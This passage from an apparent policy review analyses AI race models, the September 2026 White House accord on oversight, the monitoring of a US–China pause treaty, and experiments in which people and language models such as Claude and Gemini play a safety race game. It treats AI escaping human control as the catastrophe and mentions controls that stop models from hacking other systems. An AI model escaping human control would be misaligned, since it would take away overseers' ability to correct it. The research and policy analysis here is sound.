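Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds responds three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it.

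If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average. The 91% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of the danger competition for the prize causes.

The size of the prize matters here, unlike in the short repeated race, because each laboratory also has an ordinary business to lose. If the winner gave away two thirds of the prize, racing laboratories would put about 8% of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. A common rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would lower the chance to 47%. Lowering it to 5.8% would require nearly six years of very slow research.

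### More laboratories, one careful laboratory and shared findings

With two laboratories instead of three, the research share falls to 11%, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, research takes up all the compute not reserved for safety, the takeoff lasts less than 15 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. This effect differs from that of splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms, because each laboratory keeps its own compute as others join.

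These figures also assume that extra laboratories don't add hazard if everybody keeps the same pace. If each laboratory adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down when new rivals enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

One laboratory does little to reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. By the model's contest formula, the careful laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

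Gan adds that a voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. But as in the one-shot race, the laboratories cannot respond to a rival that breaks the pledge, and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on such responses.

Open publication would remove both reasons to race. If all three laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. An extra hour of research by one laboratory would move that frontier only a third as far as it would have moved a private one. The laboratory would gain a third of the time saving and bear a third of the extra hazard, which is the same trade-off the industry faces as a whole. Laboratories would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

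Publication would probably be less effective in practice than in the model. A laboratory that published six months late would keep a six-month lead, and one that kept its best work private could still race. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. The model defines catastrophe as AI escaping human control, so it leaves out the risk that people might misuse what the laboratories published. The result therefore gives little support for publishing everything, though it is a reason to study how secrecy affects a race.

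### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
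- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The four steps are voluntary for now, though according to the text it may make sense to turn them into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended without signing.

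The accord does not limit how fast laboratories develop AI, so in the model each one gains as much as before from speeding up, and the race continues. Audits could still make laboratories do more safety work, so Gan calculates what would happen if every laboratory had to devote a larger share of its compute to safety.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
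|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the racing risk by 21 percentage points, a large benefit from audits alone. The benefit would be larger, but the laboratories race faster because speed has become less dangerous. They also race faster if audits make safety research more productive, and the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

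The model probably overstates this response because revenue from customers doesn't count in the laboratories' payoffs. In the last row, the laboratories therefore use all their compute for safety and research and leave none for customers. A real company that had to devote 25% of its compute to safety would find it hard to raise its research share at all.

Audits might also slow a company's development directly, if its board committee stopped a training run until engineers had fixed a fault. The model doesn't include such pauses, and the accord doesn't say when a company must stop. Developers also choose and pay the auditors, which raises the usual doubts about independence.

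A common rule on speed would face legal and political obstacles. If the laboratories agreed on it among themselves, they would run into the antitrust problem again, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in its guide *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A law would avoid that problem, but President Trump opposes binding AI regulation. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

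### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgements in a worked example by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the group judges that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

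Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put 50% of their compute into research, then sets the contest's sensitivity to an early finish so that 50% is an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for laboratories to race this fast, but it is not evidence that they do. Halving the sensitivity would give a research share of 8% and a risk of 49%, and doubling it would give 95% and 81%.

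For some inputs, no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium:

- The fit fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month of exposure is then more dangerous, so the extra exposure cancels more of the benefit of waiting. With a nine-month period, it cancels over half of that benefit at a 50% research share, compared with about a quarter in the baseline. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either by nearly stopping or by racing flat out.
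- It fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience and the hazard externality alone then push laboratories beyond 50%, and there is nothing left for the contest to explain.
- It also fails if the 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49%, or if having models in use causes more than about 79% of the hazard.

The 11.8% limit matters most for interpreting the results, because in surveys, AI researchers give median estimates between 5% and 10%. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, so its probability should be higher than an estimate that also covers slower futures. That is reasonable, but a reader who thinks a full-speed takeoff has only a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe can't use the split between the two causes.

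### A rival abroad

The 5.8% under a common rule also depends on the assumption that no foreign country is racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that is six months behind and doesn't slow down. If the leading country's laboratories followed the common rule, the rival would overtake them after about 14 months.

To stay ahead until it finished, the leading country would have to put at least 0.85% of its compute into research. The worldwide chance of catastrophe would then be 72%, compared with 80% if both countries raced. The best constant share, 2.5%, would lower the chance to 57%, and more than half of the remaining risk would come from the rival's systems.

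Some domestic rules increase the risk. When there is no rival, a ceiling on the monthly hazard lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. But with a rival, it raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period and lets the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. A government with a determined foreign competitor therefore can't rely on a rule that slows only its own developers, however well designed.

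### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, disputes the argument by critics of a moratorium that each state would do better to race, whatever the other did. In its model, two states either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields, or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both.

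Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with little uncertainty about how capability translates into success. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is no better than 0.5 once C reaches about 1.6, so neither state gains by racing alone and a mutual pause is stable. Pausing while the rival races becomes the better choice only when C reaches about 8.9, because the pausing state wins only 18% of the time and may still suffer a catastrophe caused by the rival.

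The outcome changes when one state has a lead. In the second row of the table, the leading state would win the race 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Lead | Both race | Either both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Large | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

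When the competitors are evenly matched, the result depends on trust across a wide range of conditions. When one has a large lead, it can pause without waiting for a promise from the laggard, and the result depends on whether the laggard fears catastrophe enough not to catch up.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. At W = 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Political leaders may believe the advantage is large. IANS reported that Trump said at the signing of the accord, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and that he added there would probably be no second place.

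Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that governments have since founded. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't measure C, because a government can found an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

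A more basic problem is that somebody always wins in this model, even when both states pause. The "pause" is actually slow, perfectly safe development, from which each state expects half of the prize. During an actual moratorium, neither state would get superintelligence. If states valued that outcome at less than 0.5, they would have to fear catastrophe more than the model implies to accept a moratorium. The model also assumes that each state knows whether the other has paused, which a treaty would have to ensure.

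### Why a treaty has a clock

The AI Futures Project has proposed a treaty called Plan A, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes as a temporary pause in frontier research by the United States and China. The pause would last from 2035 to 2040, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan asks how long such a treaty could last if either country can cheat.

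The follower advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's knowledge. This contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader has those 12 months, its response window, to discover cheating and restart its own programme.

Both countries gain if the treaty holds. A 36-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 2.3%. In the game that Gan uses to study cheating, each country values the outcomes as follows:

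| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the treaty needs monitoring. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which is no more than 2.5 when p is at least 32%. Inspections can deter a country without being close to certain to catch it. (They would not stop a country that cheated anyway, which would still succeed 68% of the time.)

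A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring to keep the same 32% chance of detecting cheating in time. If inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times per month, and the window is w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from the treaty, so m can be at most 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

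The window shrinks even if both countries obey the treaty, because they keep adding computing power. The later a country starts to cheat, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
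| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs so much that both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither country would agree to pay for the monitoring. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the problem.

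The date moves considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the treaty can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

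The game ends at 31.8 months because the rest of the 36-month pause is too short for cheating to succeed. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to keep. The last row shows that a treaty between two countries of similar strength would be harder to enforce. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from six months behind, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. That treaty could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

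None of these dates comes close to Plan A's five years. But they arrive only because compute keeps growing. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would postpone them indefinitely, as long as inspectors could verify the freeze and nobody found ways to do the same research with less compute.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the payoffs or the monitoring cost. The example assumes a 10% risk if both countries pause and 40% if both race, which is much milder than the takeoff scenario. If a race carried that scenario's 80% risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the treaty can then last until month 10.4. A greater fear of catastrophe makes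 a pause more stable in the model of Roussel and colleagues, but it can also weaken the threat that enforces a treaty.

The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the underlying simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish first, at month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, would have nobody to learn from. Cheating helps a country only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country could use it before either side finished.

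The low risk after a pause also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff can end the danger from the other's systems. If it can't, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%, because the follower still has to complete its own takeoff. Shared safety research would then matter more than which country finishes first.

Monitoring may not yet be possible. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no existing technology could verify with confidence that China had stopped. In Gan's terms, the monitoring cost would then be far above 27, and the treaty would fail immediately.

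## What people and language models do in the race game

In these models, the modeller chooses or derives how developers respond to rivals. Experiments can check whether people respond similarly under comparable incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), reports one such experiment, which uses a short version of the repeated race in which each developer bears its own risk.

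### The rules of the experiment

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company competing for technological supremacy:

1. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps.
2. Both then received a small payoff and saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.
3. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.
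4. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100. Tied players got 50 each.
5. The winner, or each tied player, then faced a possible setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race.

The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

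These were the payoffs for a single round:

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An unsafe move always earned 1.4 more than a safe move in that round. The risk from unsafe moves applied only at the end of the game, and only to a player who won or tied. A loser kept its round payoffs no matter how many unsafe moves it had made.

The next table gives a player's expected total over the whole race if both players stick to one choice throughout.

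| Own choice and rival's choice | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the risk from unsafe development is 10%, developing unsafely is better whatever the rival does. At 60%, a player should choose safety only if it believes its rival is more than 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, a 3% likelihood is enough. People who reasoned this way would be much more careful at 90% than at 60%.

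But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, and one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race at 90% risk, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected total from 59 to 99. Some unsafe play therefore makes sense at every level of risk, so the share of unsafe moves does not measure only recklessness.

### Two predictions that failed

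Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played.

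The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. This group acted unsafely 64.0% of the time, significantly more than the other two in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) The three groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that even a large cut in private risk makes people less careful.

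### What seemed to matter instead

Domingos and Han then looked for patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. They had not predicted these patterns, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that unsafe moves followed a rival's unsafe moves. In the fullest regression the coefficient was 0.607, which means that the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just made one. For somebody who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, the chance would rise to 65%. (This applies to a player who had just been safe and was about level with the rival.)

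The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. In the preregistered regression, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. That regression gives each pair its own baseline, which may absorb some of the influence the two players had on each other earlier in the race. Neither figure isolates a causal effect, because every move depends on the whole history before it.

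The effect of race position is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The coefficients of the fullest regression imply that being one step further ahead multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by these amounts:

| Previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the odds |
|---|---|
| Both were safe | × 0.74 |
| The player was safe, the rival unsafe | × 0.92 |
| The player was unsafe, the rival safe | × 1.19 |
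| Both were unsafe | × 1.23 |

People who had just played safe were thus more likely to play unsafe when they fell behind, while people who had just played unsafe were less likely to do so. Even the result in the first row is only just significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Leaders and laggards are also hard to compare because unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to be unsafe anyway.

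The first pattern has a simpler explanation than the fear of falling behind that Domingos and Han propose. Under the game's rules, a player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback and earns 1.4 more per round by being unsafe. Real laboratories lack this protection, since an accident can also ruin a company in second place.

People who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later, with odds about 1.2 times higher. This result is not statistically significant in the most complete regression, which explains little of the variation in people's choices.

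### Fitting a model to the choices

To interpret these patterns, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe and another always plays unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, but one starts safe and the other unsafe. Strategies spread by the imitation process described earlier.

When selection is strong (β = 2), one strategy takes over at each level of risk. At 10% risk, that strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy.

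The last of these works because of the rule that protects losers. Against an unsafe rival, a copier that starts safe stays half a step behind for the whole race. In a nine-round race at 90% risk, it loses the prize but keeps 16.6 in round payoffs, while the winner can expect only 11.8 after allowing for a setback. In the theoretical race, the same half step made copying useless because coming second brought no comparable reward.

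People did not converge on one strategy, so the model fits better when selection is very weak (β = 0.01). At β = 2, an agent almost always copies another that earns 10 more. At β = 0.01, it has only a 62% chance of copying one that earns 50 more, and all four strategies remain common.

This fit doesn't show that imitation produced the behaviour. Each participant played one race and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could copy a more successful strategy. Weak selection fits best mainly because it keeps the model close to an equal mix of the four strategies. Half of all moves in that mix would be unsafe, not far from the 56–64% among participants.

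### Language models play the same race

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played the two-player race. They tested two small OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself, producing 60 sequences of moves to compare with 340 from people.

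Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The next table shows how five of the models responded to risk, next to people and the evolutionary model with strong selection. (The human figures leave out the first round.)

| Share of unsafe moves | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
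|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round at low risk and in almost none at high risk. This policy is sensible for a model that plays only against a copy of itself, because two players who are always unsafe earn slightly more than two safe players at 10% risk and far less at 90%.

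The models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar sequences from the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5 nano's sequences fell into three of them, and every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. GPT-5.4 nano was the exception, with about half its sequences matching none of the patterns.

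Some of this uniformity comes from the design. Each human pair consisted of two different people, while a model that plays a copy of itself never meets a different style. Sixty sequences from one model are also more like repeated play by one person than a sample of sixty people.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These races don't test the theoretical result that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

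### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers already use language models to play people and firms in simulations of AI policy. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), for example, describes one such simulation of AI adoption. In the simulated market for AI evaluation described earlier, the choice of language model affected how much developers spent on safety. The race results suggest that this dependence on the model could be a serious problem, since choosing a different one could move the share of unsafe development from 17% to 83%.

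Picking the model whose average is closest to the human one would not solve this. GPT-5.4 nano's rate of unsafe moves is within about seven percentage points of the human rate at every level of risk, but its moves seem to depend on different things. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move, the rival's previous move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. A simulation based on that model might reproduce today's average and still mispredict the effect of a policy that works by changing what rivals do, such as a safety pledge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's previous move supplied 51% of the weight, close to the human figure, but the model was unsafe less than half as often as people.

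Giving the language models personalities makes the modeller's influence even stronger. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the description of a company's executive changed from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, so a modeller who describes one laboratory as bold and another as careful has largely decided the result beforehand. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

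A model may also choose a move without having followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The newer models may do much better, but the full test covered only Qwen, so anyone who wants to use them in a policy simulation should run the same test on them first.

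Language models also differ from people in other games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no combination of model settings that reproduced the spread of human choices, and attributes that spread to differences between people. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, in which people outperformed language models. It concludes that the models are "not reliable substitutes for human subjects". *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that simulated players agreed with human experts on about half of 21 possible actions in a war game.

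Mixing several language models would add variety, but a modeller would still need human data to choose the proportions. For now, such simulations are better for finding faults in a proposed rule than for estimating how many firms would obey it.

### From the game to real laboratories

People may not be good stand-ins for laboratories either. The prize in the human experiment was worth £2, and a participant could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed payment of £2. An unsafe move earned about 3 pence more than a safe one. Some participants may have taken risks out of curiosity, while an executive who takes risks could lose a company. Laboratories also have boards, lawyers and investors who might slow a decision or push it forward.

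The experiment had no regulator, and its only risk was private. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* emphasises that real laboratories bear only part of the hazard they add, so fear of an accident may restrain them less. But a shared disaster would also hit the loser, who was safe in the experiment. One therefore can't simply adjust the 56% up or down to get a figure for laboratories.

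Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. But every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat it, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. A group that developed the technology without rivals, with the same payoffs and risks, would have provided a comparison.

The result about rivals' moves has clearer implications for policy, if it holds up. Participants saw each other's choices immediately, whereas laboratories can hide much of their safety work. Greater openness might help careful firms reassure one another, but when one firm cuts corners, it could also lead others to follow sooner. Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments.

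Role-playing exercises resemble real organisations a little more closely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally, and some put it off until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Deception occurred even when teams had signed agreements to slow down.

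These observations are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, not systematic measurements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing partly results from the rules.

Laboratories' own records would be better evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that developers often cut short planned safety evaluations when a competitor announces a breakthrough. Researchers could test this by comparing the evaluations a laboratory planned with those it completed, before and after its rivals' releases. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could collect this data and, if the companies allow it, publish it.
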